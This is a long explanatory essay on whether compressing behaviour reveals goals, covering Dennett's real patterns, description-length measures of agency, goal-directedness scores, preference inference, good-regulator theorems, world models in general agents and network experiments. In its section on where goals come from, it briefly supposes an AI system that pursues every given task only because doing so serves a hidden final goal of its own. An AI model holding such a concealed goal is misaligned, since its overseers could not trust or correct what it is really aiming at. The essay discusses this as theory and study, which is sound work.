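In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) asks when a pattern in some data is really there. He prints six frames of 900 dots each, all made by a program that drew five black bars and then added varying amounts of random noise. Describing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. If nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 70 bits. If a quarter of them are wrong, it takes about 730 bits, which is still an improvement. If half are wrong, mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

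He applies the same standard to beliefs and desires. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that believes and wants things. His main example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a huge arrangement of these cells can work as a computer and play chess. Someone who knows the rule can predict every cell exactly, but only by calculating the states of trillions of cells over many generations. It is much quicker to recognise the arrangement as a chess player and work out White's best move, which will usually give the right prediction. Much of the advantage is in computing time, which description length does not measure.

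Two observers may find different patterns in the same person's behaviour. One may use a simple account of her desires that often predicts wrongly, and the other a complicated account that is wrong less often. Both could predict her behaviour far better than chance and still disagree about what she will do on some important occasion. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which account gives her real beliefs and desires.

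### A hundred recorded moves

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room that we divide into a 10 by 10 grid. We know the layout and where each trip starts, and we record a hundred moves over about a dozen trips. Each move goes north, south, east or west, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the full list takes 200 bits.

Now suppose that "head for this cell", where the cell contains the charging dock, correctly predicts every move but five. Naming one cell out of a hundred takes log₂ 100 bits, or about 7. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose which five of the hundred moves are exceptions, so identifying them takes about 26 bits. At each exception the robot made one of three other moves, which adds 5 × log₂ 3, or about 8 bits. The exceptions therefore cost 34 bits, and the whole description costs

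7 + 34 + L(planner) = 41 + L(planner).

The planner is a procedure that finds a shortest route to any given cell and chooses between routes of equal length. The goal gives the shorter description only if the planner takes fewer than 159 bits. That is about 20 characters of text, and a route-finding program in an ordinary programming language would be longer. So for a hundred moves, the plain list may well be shorter.

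The goal compresses a longer record better, because we need to describe the planner only once. Listing a thousand moves takes 2,000 bits. If the robot still deviates five times in a hundred, the goal and the exceptions take about 370 bits, so the description using the goal is shorter if the planner takes less than about 1,630 bits. An observer who already has a route-finder, perhaps from studying other robots, doesn't need to count its length. Whether the goal compresses the behaviour therefore depends partly on what the observer already knows, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language.

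A reflex rule may be shorter than either description. If the robot goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns right, the rule needs one response for "wall ahead" and another for "no wall". Each is chosen from four, so the rule takes 4 bits plus a little for the format. No single destination would predict these moves as well, because the robot never stops at any cell.

A reflex can be the shorter description even when the robot reliably ends up in one place. If the dock is in the north-west corner of an empty room, the rule "go north until you can't, then go west" gets the robot there without a planner. But if the dock is in the middle of the room behind some furniture, the robot needs different moves in different places. A table with one move for each of the other 99 cells takes 198 bits. If someone moves the dock, nearly all of the table may have to change, whereas the goal description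 changes by only 7 bits. So a goal is most useful as a description when a system reaches the same end from many starting points and by different routes.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a probability. They describe a *device* directly, by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. For inputs x and outputs y, they define

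M_device(y | x) = Σ_d 2^(−ℓ(d)) · d(y | x)

M_agent(y | x) = Σ_u w(u) · π_u(y | x).

The first sum runs over possible devices d, each weighted by its length ℓ(d) in bits, as in Solomonoff's predictor. The second runs over possible utility functions u. Here π_u is the policy of an agent that usually takes a best action for u but sometimes errs, and w(u) is the weight given to that goal in advance. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, then

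P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Since a code length is the negative logarithm of a probability, each bit that the agent description saves doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat near the boundary, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. They also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can play well by choosing moves directly from the board position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system that only reacts can therefore still be easiest to describe by its goal.

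They tested the method on an object that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions gave a response to each combination of the last move and the kind of cell ahead. The table gives the resulting code lengths, converted to bits.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
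| Running in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The inefficient route still counts as an agent's route because its balloon was hard to reach, and an object without the goal of reaching it would probably not have got there. Both descriptions of the random moves take slightly more than the 200 bits needed to list them, as expected if the moves have no pattern.

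These lengths exclude the planner that the agent descriptions rely on. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device may itself contain a planner, so if we ignore computing time, describing an agent as a device adds at most the planner's length. The bound weakens if the prior also penalises slow programs, because the device is then penalised for the time it spends planning. But if the agent's planning time is still not penalised, almost anything may look like an agent, so they suggest penalising agents' goals more heavily to compensate. Such choices can decide a close case, so they offer a definition of agency relative to an observer.

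### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score that has a value for every policy and does not sort systems into two classes. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at each one. The models π′ describe agents that pursue U with different degrees of skill, each acting as randomly as its level of success allows. For a single decision, such a model gives an action a probability proportional to e^(βq), where q is the action's expected utility. When β is 0 the model acts at random, and when β is large it nearly always picks the best action. MEG is the number of bits that the best of these models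 saves, compared with treating every option as equally likely. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures are smaller by a factor of about 1.44.)

A mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 percent of the time. Recording each run without knowing the goal takes 1 bit. Using a model that gives probability 0.8 to running towards the cheese reduces this to 0.72 bits on average, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores the full bit. The cleaning robot could score at most 200 bits for its hundred moves.

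The score ignores how long U's description is, so it needs another way to rule out contrived utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness only towards chosen variables, such as a robot's position, and exclude the robot's own actions. If U could depend freely on the actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, as in Shah's objection. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

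MacDermott and colleagues proved that doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged and that a system scores zero for anything it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores just as high as one that always runs towards it, because the score measures only how unlikely it is that the mouse's behaviour is related to the cheese by accident. The researchers note that one could add a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

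Their experiments used a windy 4 by 10 grid where the agent had to reach a goal square without being blown into a cliff. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The optimal policy's score for the true reward also fell, because more policies would succeed by luck. But when they used an algorithm to find the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. The goal that best compresses an agent's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the goal it was optimising.

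Another of their theorems implies that if a robot can affect its battery only by reaching the dock, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards being at the dock as towards having a full battery. So we can't tell from a good score whether an aim is final or just a step towards something else, and cross-task goal consistency is about final aims.

The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of a building and get very different scores. A utility function may predict behaviour well in one place only because it correlates there with the system's true goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could distinguish a true goal from such a correlate, since the true goal should still predict behaviour when the situation changes, but they leave this to future work.

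*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in their definition. It argues that researchers who try to locate goals inside a system also struggle to say where a goal begins and ends, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The measurement does depend on the observer's choice of variables and rival descriptions, but two observers who make the same choices will calculate that a goal saves the same number of bits.

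### Every utility maximiser compresses something

All these tests compress a record of behaviour. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) instead applies compression to the outcomes an agent brings about. He shows that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising an expected description length, which at first seems to connect compression to goals.

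Take any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes x, and define a probability distribution by

P(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ_x 2^(u(x)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best code for this distribution uses −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x, so

code length of x = log₂ Z − u(x).

Averaging over the outcomes that might follow an action a gives

expected code length after a = log₂ Z − E[u(x) | a].

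Because Z is the same whatever the agent does, the action with the highest expected utility is always the one with the shortest expected code.

For the delivery robot, with its utilities of 10, 4 and 0 for a punctual, late or lost parcel, Z = 1024 + 16 + 1 = 1041, and log₂ Z is about 10.02. A punctual parcel then takes 0.02 bits to encode, a late one 6.02 and a lost one 10.02. In dry weather, the bridge gives an expected length of 1.02 bits, compared with 6.02 for the road. After rain, the bridge gives 7.02 bits, so the robot takes the road, as it did when maximising utility.

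The derivation gives every utility function u over these outcomes a matching code, so the equivalence gives no reason to expect one goal over another. For a vandal who assigns utility 10 to a lost parcel and 0 to a punctual one, it produces a code in which lost parcels take 0.02 bits, and the vandal also "minimises description length" by losing as many parcels as possible. The equivalence also starts from an agent that already has a utility function, so it can't show that a system which compresses well will acquire one.

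The outcomes don't have to be simple in any ordinary sense. One commenter on the post imagined wanting a wall with as many pigeon cubbyholes as possible, and pointed out that every new hole makes the wall more complex. Wentworth replied that the code should then give smooth walls even longer descriptions than elaborate ones. Another commenter imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and an agent that dislikes a random quarter of the world's possible states. Confining the world to the states the agent likes shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58. Yet writing down the agent's utility function would take an astronomically long list, because the disliked states have no pattern. The equivalence shortens the code for outcomes but doesn't limit how long the goal's description can be.

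The code is also separate from the agent's world model. In the post, one probability model describes what will happen, and a second describes what the optimiser is pushing the world towards. The expected code length is the entropy of the first model (how unpredictable the outcome is) plus a measure of how far the first model differs from the second. A learner reduces this kind of difference by changing its model to fit the world, whereas Wentworth's optimiser changes the world to fit a fixed model. For example, someone who seeds clouds to make the weather fit a model needs a preference about rain, which a weather forecaster doesn't need.

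If utilities have no upper limit, Z may be infinite. Wentworth handles this by comparing the code lengths of different outcomes, since the infinite part is the same for all of them and cancels. He presents the equivalence as a possible foundation for a theory of agents, and notes that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably already said something similar. Commenters later confirmed that Friston's theory of active inference contains nearly the same formula.

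### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

To learn what a system values, an observer has to separate its goal from its competence. Someone who sets an alarm for six and then stays in bed may want to get up but lack willpower, or may want to stay in bed and have set the alarm only out of habit. An observer may naturally hope that the simpler explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour may not reveal its preferences. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and produces a policy. An explanation of a policy π is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. Such a planner exists for every policy and every reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π. Without assumptions about the planner,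 behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Preferring short explanations would help if it excluded the absurd pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
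- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof is short. Any pair (p, R) that explains π also specifies π, because we can apply p to R. From π, a short program can build any of the degenerate pairs. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, we get

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that explains π, where c is small in any reasonable language. Even the shortest explanation can therefore beat the degenerate pairs by only a few bits.

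A similar argument covers opposite goals. From any pair (p, R) we can make the pair (−p, −R), in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner makes it as low as possible. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and their descriptions are nearly the same length. So we can't use simplicity to tell whether the cleaning robot wants to reach its dock and is good at it, or wants to avoid the dock and is exceptionally bad at it.

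This is consistent with the calculation for the hundred moves, where naming the dock saved many bits over a long record. Instead of the list of moves, the degenerate pair can contain the same route-finder and the same seven bits for the dock, with the whole program labelled a planner and the reward set to zero. The saving is real under either labelling, but simplicity doesn't determine which part of the program to call the goal.

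Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that for humans the explanation we would accept is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of human planning would have to quantify many biases and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may give different answers on different occasions. The conjecture is less convincing for a robot whose engineer wrote a short route-finder and entered the position of the dock. The explanation we would accept for the robot might be as short as the degenerate ones, but a tie in length would still not identify the goal.

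One reply is to assume a particular kind of planner. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often assume that people usually choose the best action and that their mistakes are random. The measures of agency above get definite answers by making similar assumptions. But human mistakes are often systematic. If the surgeon stays in bed nine mornings out of ten, this assumption implies that he prefers to be there, whatever he says in the evening.

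Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some specially designed languages would make the correct explanation the shortest, so they restrict the theorem to languages that can express operations like reversing a reward in a few bits. Designing a language that favours the right answer would require already knowing a good deal about human values and human mistakes.

A more practical objection is that people infer one another's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which choices count as mistakes. They call these *normative assumptions* and say an AI system would need some too, because it can't derive them from any amount of observed behaviour. They hope a few simple ones will be enough.

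Their theorem concerns only behaviour, so examining the mechanism remains an option. If an engineer opened the cleaning robot and found a stored position that the route-finder reads, changing that position might send the robot somewhere else. This would be a good reason to call the stored position the robot's goal. MacDermott and colleagues think reverse-engineering a network could have advantages over observing its behaviour, but in 2024 they considered reverse-engineering too young a field to rely on.

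### One goal or several

If naming a goal shortens the description of a system's behaviour, that is good evidence that the goal will help predict what the system does in similar situations. For example, someone who knows that a robot heads for its dock can expect it to go around a chair that was not there yesterday, which they could not predict from a list of yesterday's moves alone. For many safety purposes, being able to predict behaviour in this way is enough, whether or not the robot "really" wants anything.

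An agent may have several goals even when one of them predicts its behaviour well. In the balloon experiment, the object that switched targets took 44 bits to describe as an agent whose goal could change, 93 as a device, and 133 as an agent with a single fixed goal. These lengths are strong evidence that the object was an agent and that its goal was not constant.

The cleaning robot might also work in ten rooms of the same size and head for a different cell in each. Naming ten cells takes about 66 bits, far fewer than listing thousands of moves. If each dock were in the cell nearest the door, a single rule might be shorter still. If the docks were in arbitrary places, the shortest accurate description would name all ten, and an observer who insisted on one destination would have to list exceptions for nine rooms. Compressing an agent's behaviour therefore doesn't remove inconsistency from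 the description if the agent is inconsistent.

The goal in the description also need not correspond to anything stored inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains matching structures. Dennett answers with another set of dot pictures, which start as blurred bands. A program repeatedly picks a few neighbouring dots and gives them all the majority colour. Sharp-edged bars gradually appear, although no step draws an edge. Many small processes in a brain or a network might produce orderly, purposeful behaviour in a similar way.

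Wentworth hopes to prove the stronger claim that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof and said that Wentworth did not yet have one. Whether a system works this way internally matters when conditions change. If someone moves the dock, a robot that plans its route can go to the new location, while a robot that has memorised a move for every cell will go to the old one.

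## Does a good world model bring goals with it?

The argument from compression holds that a capable system must have a compact model of the world, and that goals come with the model or form alongside it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the first claim in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world internally. The question of whether he was right is partly mathematical, and the best-known theorem on it predates his paper.

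### Does control require a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that nothing can control a system well without modelling it. They use "regulator" for anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, and measure its success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a greenhouse has a heater. On a cold day the temperature is 20 degrees with the heater on and 10 with it off, and on a mild day it is 30 or 20. A regulator that heats only on cold days always gets 20 degrees. If it sometimes left the heater off on cold days, the temperature would vary, and always choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome would make it vary less. So an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. If two actions lead to the same outcome, it can always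 use one of them without losing anything. The action of the simplest optimal regulator is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

That is a very weak sense of "model". A heater that is permanently off would count as a model of a cellar that stays at 12 degrees in all weather. Any constant outcome also counts as success under the theorem, so it doesn't specify which temperature a regulator should target. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He also points out that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect information about the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes a different restriction by allowing outcomes to be partly random.

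Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which an agent really has to store a model. Imagine a navigator who studies an atlas, makes notes, and only later learns where the ship is going. Four things must be true:

- The navigator has to make the best possible decisions.
- The information arrives in stages, first the atlas and then the destination.
- Paper is scarce, so the notes must be as short as possible.
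- The possible voyages are varied enough that any difference in what the atlas implies about the sea would change the best course on at least one of them.

The notes must then hold exactly the information in the navigator's *posterior*, the probabilities the atlas supports for each possible state of the sea, but they can encode it in any way. If no voyage depended on the depth of a harbour, the best notes would leave that depth out.

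Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) argue in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. The model may then exist only in the observer's description, as with Dennett's patterns.

### Reading a world model off a policy

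*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals. The result doesn't require the agents to be optimal or to satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and does not change over time. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

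A simple goal is to reach some state, or to take some action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, such as "clean the kitchen, then return to the dock", and into either-or goals, which the agent achieves by completing any one of several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and outputs an action.

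Competence means satisfying a *regret bound*. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 90 percent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. Given such an agent with n greater than 1, the theorem says that its policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

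|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof shows how to get the estimate. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.7, but we don't know that probability. The robot will push the door ten times, returning to the same spot each time. It must pursue either "at most r openings" or "more than r openings", and it succeeds if it achieves the one it pursues. Its choice of action reveals which one that is.

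With r = 6, "more than six" has a 65 percent chance and "at most six" has 35 percent, so an optimal robot goes for more than six. With r = 7, "at most seven" has a 62 percent chance, so the robot switches. We can infer from this switch that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. If the choice is about a hundred pushes, the switch comes at r = 70 and narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. We only need to check what the policy would do for each r, so nobody has to push the door. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

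Longer goals therefore require better knowledge. For the door, with δ = 0.2, the theorem allows an error of 0.23 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals up to depth 1,001 must know the door's probability to within about 0.06. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, however, the allowed error at depth 101 is 0.005, five times the true probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

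Brooks's view still holds for short-sighted agents, which may not need a world model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action. They prove that its policy implies no useful bound on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which of two doors is more likely to open, but it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

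In one experiment, agents received more and more experience in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, and a world model was extracted from each. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound, but the extracted models were still accurate on average.

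The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues say, it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem also covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, which excludes nearly all real ones.

The argument from compression has another gap. The theorem applies to any internal design, including a huge table that lists an action for every history and every goal. Such a table would contain the world model, as would a small network that had learned a few laws. So the theorem is good evidence that general agents must know a lot about the world, but it doesn't limit the number of bits they use to store what they know.

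### Where the goal comes from

This theorem takes the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues describe how any two of a world model, a goal and a policy help to determine the third, but none of these inferences gets a goal from a world model alone. A planner works out a policy from a world model and a goal. An observer can try to infer the goal from the policy and a world model, with the difficulties that Armstrong and Mindermann found. The new theorem recovers the world model from the policy and the goals.

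The robot at the door must be equally ready to keep the number of openings low or to make it high. If it preferred open doors and acted on that preference, it would do badly at one of the two goals and could violate the regret bound. An agent that is generally competent in this sense cannot have a final goal that overrides the goals people give it.

An AI system might pursue every goal it receives because doing so serves some other, final goal. The theorem doesn't show that the system has such a goal, but it doesn't rule one out either. A builder will put up a church or a casino for the same fee, and we can infer little from that about what he does with the money. We could also say that the robot has one context-independent goal, to do whatever the input specifies, but we still couldn't predict what it will do without knowing the input.

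Wentworth's navigator also gets the destination from someone else, and AIXI's reward comes from outside its predictor. In all three cases, the mathematics separates knowledge from goals by design. This shows that excellent knowledge is compatible with many different goals, but not that learned systems will keep the two separate.

Knowledge affects which goals a system can have. A chess program with no concept of a paperclip cannot try to make paperclips, and learning the concept would make that goal possible. But a system can have a concept without caring about what it refers to. A locksmith and a burglar may understand the same lock equally well and still want different things.

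The *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, generalises this to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. "Almost" allows for exceptions such as an agent too simple to represent a complicated goal. On this view, a very intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its final goal and need not come to see that goal as silly.

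Richard Ngo points out that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. A manufacturer could paint any car any colour, but red may still be more common on sports cars than on hearses. Ngo thinks it would be extreme to claim that goals and beliefs are unrelated in practice. If they were unrelated, a superintelligence would be as likely as a human to have goals about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. He seems clearly right. The thesis refutes the claim that intelligence logically implies a particular goal, but someone who claims only a tendency can accept the thesis and argue about how training works.

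### When knowledge and goals are hard to separate

The best reply to the locksmith and toxicologist examples is that real minds may not store knowledge and goals separately. Ngo observes that, in humans, having a goal often seems roughly equivalent to having a deep-rooted belief that achieving it would be good. If a mind stores its goals in the same form as its beliefs, a process that reorganises its beliefs may reorganise its goals too. Millidge's view that a clean separation takes extra resources also supports this reply.

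An agent's knowledge may also reflect what it has been trying to do. If Wentworth's navigator had sailed only to spice ports, the shortest adequate notes would describe those ports in detail and ignore most of the coast. A stranger could guess the ship's trade from the notes. Similarly, an AI system that learns to drive will probably learn more about clouds, which bring rain, than about aeroplanes.

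But this connection weakens as an agent becomes more general. A spice merchant and a pirate would keep the same notes if each needed notes adequate for every possible voyage. Wentworth's theorem implies that an agent with a rich enough set of tasks should keep the full posterior, which depends on the evidence and not on any particular task. However, the theorem concerns what an optimal agent stores, and a trained network might still use the same internal features to represent both beliefs and goals.

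Even if knowledge and goals are thoroughly mixed, the mixture could contain more than one goal. A person's beliefs about what is good can be as numerous as their beliefs about anything else, and they can conflict.

### How compact are the world models that networks learn?

The argument also assumes that trained networks reduce what they know to a few rules. Several experiments test this in small worlds whose rules the researchers know.

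In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for trips through Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every move. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks. On new trips, 96 to 99 percent of their directions were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

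Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. The researchers describe a version of Connect Four with a thousand rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

They therefore devised two stricter tests. In the *compression* test, two routes lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so any continuation valid after one is valid after the other. A network that accepts a continuation after only one of them is treating the intersection as two different places. In the *distinction* test, two routes lead to different situations, and the network should accept a continuation that is valid in only one of them only after the route that leads there. A perfect map scores 1.00 on both tests.

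| Training routes | Legal next move | Current intersection readable from the network | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the third network's directions, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors in the directions don't fully explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan.

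The missing map hurt the first network's performance when it was forced off its chosen route. The researchers sometimes replaced its next move with the valid move it rated least likely. Doing this for 1 percent of moves cut its share of valid routes from 99 to 66 percent, and doing it for 10 percent cut the share to 6 percent. The network trained on random walks did far better. With half its moves replaced by random valid ones, 97 percent of its routes were still valid.

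These results don't contradict the theorem about general agents, even though the networks took a destination as input and usually reached it, because the networks had learned only one kind of task. The theorem requires competence at long and peculiar sequences of goals, such as going back to the same corner a hundred times, and a network that gets lost after one detour lacks that competence. The theorem and the network results both suggest that an agent needs an accurate model to meet varied demands but not to do a narrow task.

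The same study tested language models on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted different further statements after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. More recent models may do better, but the result shows that a model can score perfectly on a task and still have an inconsistent picture of it.

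Planetary orbits are a natural test of compact knowledge because Newton's law describes so many of them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict them accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had reduced the orbits to Newton's law should need few examples to get the forces right. The transformer's force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found nonsensical laws that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

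They repeated the test in other domains by training a network on many small, invented tasks and checking which situations it treated alike. A network that had learned the board game Othello tended to treat positions alike if they had the same legal moves, even when the boards were different. The set of legal moves is a compact summary for predicting the next move, but it doesn't fully describe the board.

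*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way the orbit network received its data. The earlier experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had no information at the start about which bins were neighbours. After training on 20 billion tokens, it had learned their order only roughly. The best linear prediction of a planet's position from the network's representations had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

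Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. They report that when they also limited its input to the last few positions, it represented Newtonian forces instead. A network with a long record of positions can continue the curve, but with only the last few it has to compute the planet's acceleration.

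An ordinary network can learn a compact law, but accurate prediction alone was not enough to make it learn one. Which of two compact descriptions it learned depended on how much of the past it had access to. The researchers also knew they were looking for Newton's law, which a short memory suits particularly well. People designing a network for an unfamiliar subject would not know which law to design for.

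*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of networks that produce the same output. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so its entire behaviour is one picture, and the activity of each unit is also a picture. One network draws a nearly symmetrical skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, using gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error.

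The two skulls look identical. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. The second network builds the left and right sides separately, and symmetry appears only at the final layer. Changing its weights just distorts the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce it. In one of their suggestive examples from large models, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but counted three chickens,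 two ducks and four geese as ten animals every time.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the second skull network was orderly at the level of combinations of units rather than single ones, and still found disorder. A harder objection to answer is that a network learning one picture gains little from reusing anything. A network that learned millions of skulls might represent symmetry once, and the researchers propose this as a future experiment. They also note that GPT-4 adds up animals correctly. It may have acquired one general procedure for adding, or it may just have enough separate procedures to cover the cases people try, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

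If large models do have fractured concepts, even a single goal could be inconsistent from one setting to another. Imagine a system that adds as GPT-3 did and whose only goal is to keep exactly nine items in stock. In an office with three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it would change nothing. On a farm with three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it would miscount the animals as ten and sell one.

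## From stored answers to learned generators

A network that had learned a single procedure for adding would count geese as reliably as erasers. One premise of the argument from compression is that training tends to produce such procedures instead of separate stored answers, for goals as well as sums. The system would have a generator that works out what to aim for in each situation, rather than a stored aim for each one. Some writers think such a generator has to start from one final goal.

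### A network that stops memorising

On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 is 13, because the hand passes 97 and starts again. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums, and each answer takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 97), so a complete table takes about 62,000 bits. The rule "add the numbers, and subtract 97 if the total is too big" takes a few hundred bits.

Suppose a researcher trains a network on half the table and tests it on the other half. The network soon gets every training sum right but most of the others wrong, so it has memorised the training answers. If the researcher keeps training it long after that, it may quite suddenly get nearly all the unseen sums right too. Power and colleagues first documented this delayed change, called *grokking*, in 2022. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), later studies found Fourier circuits inside networks after the change. Roughly,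 these circuits treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation, much as a clock does.

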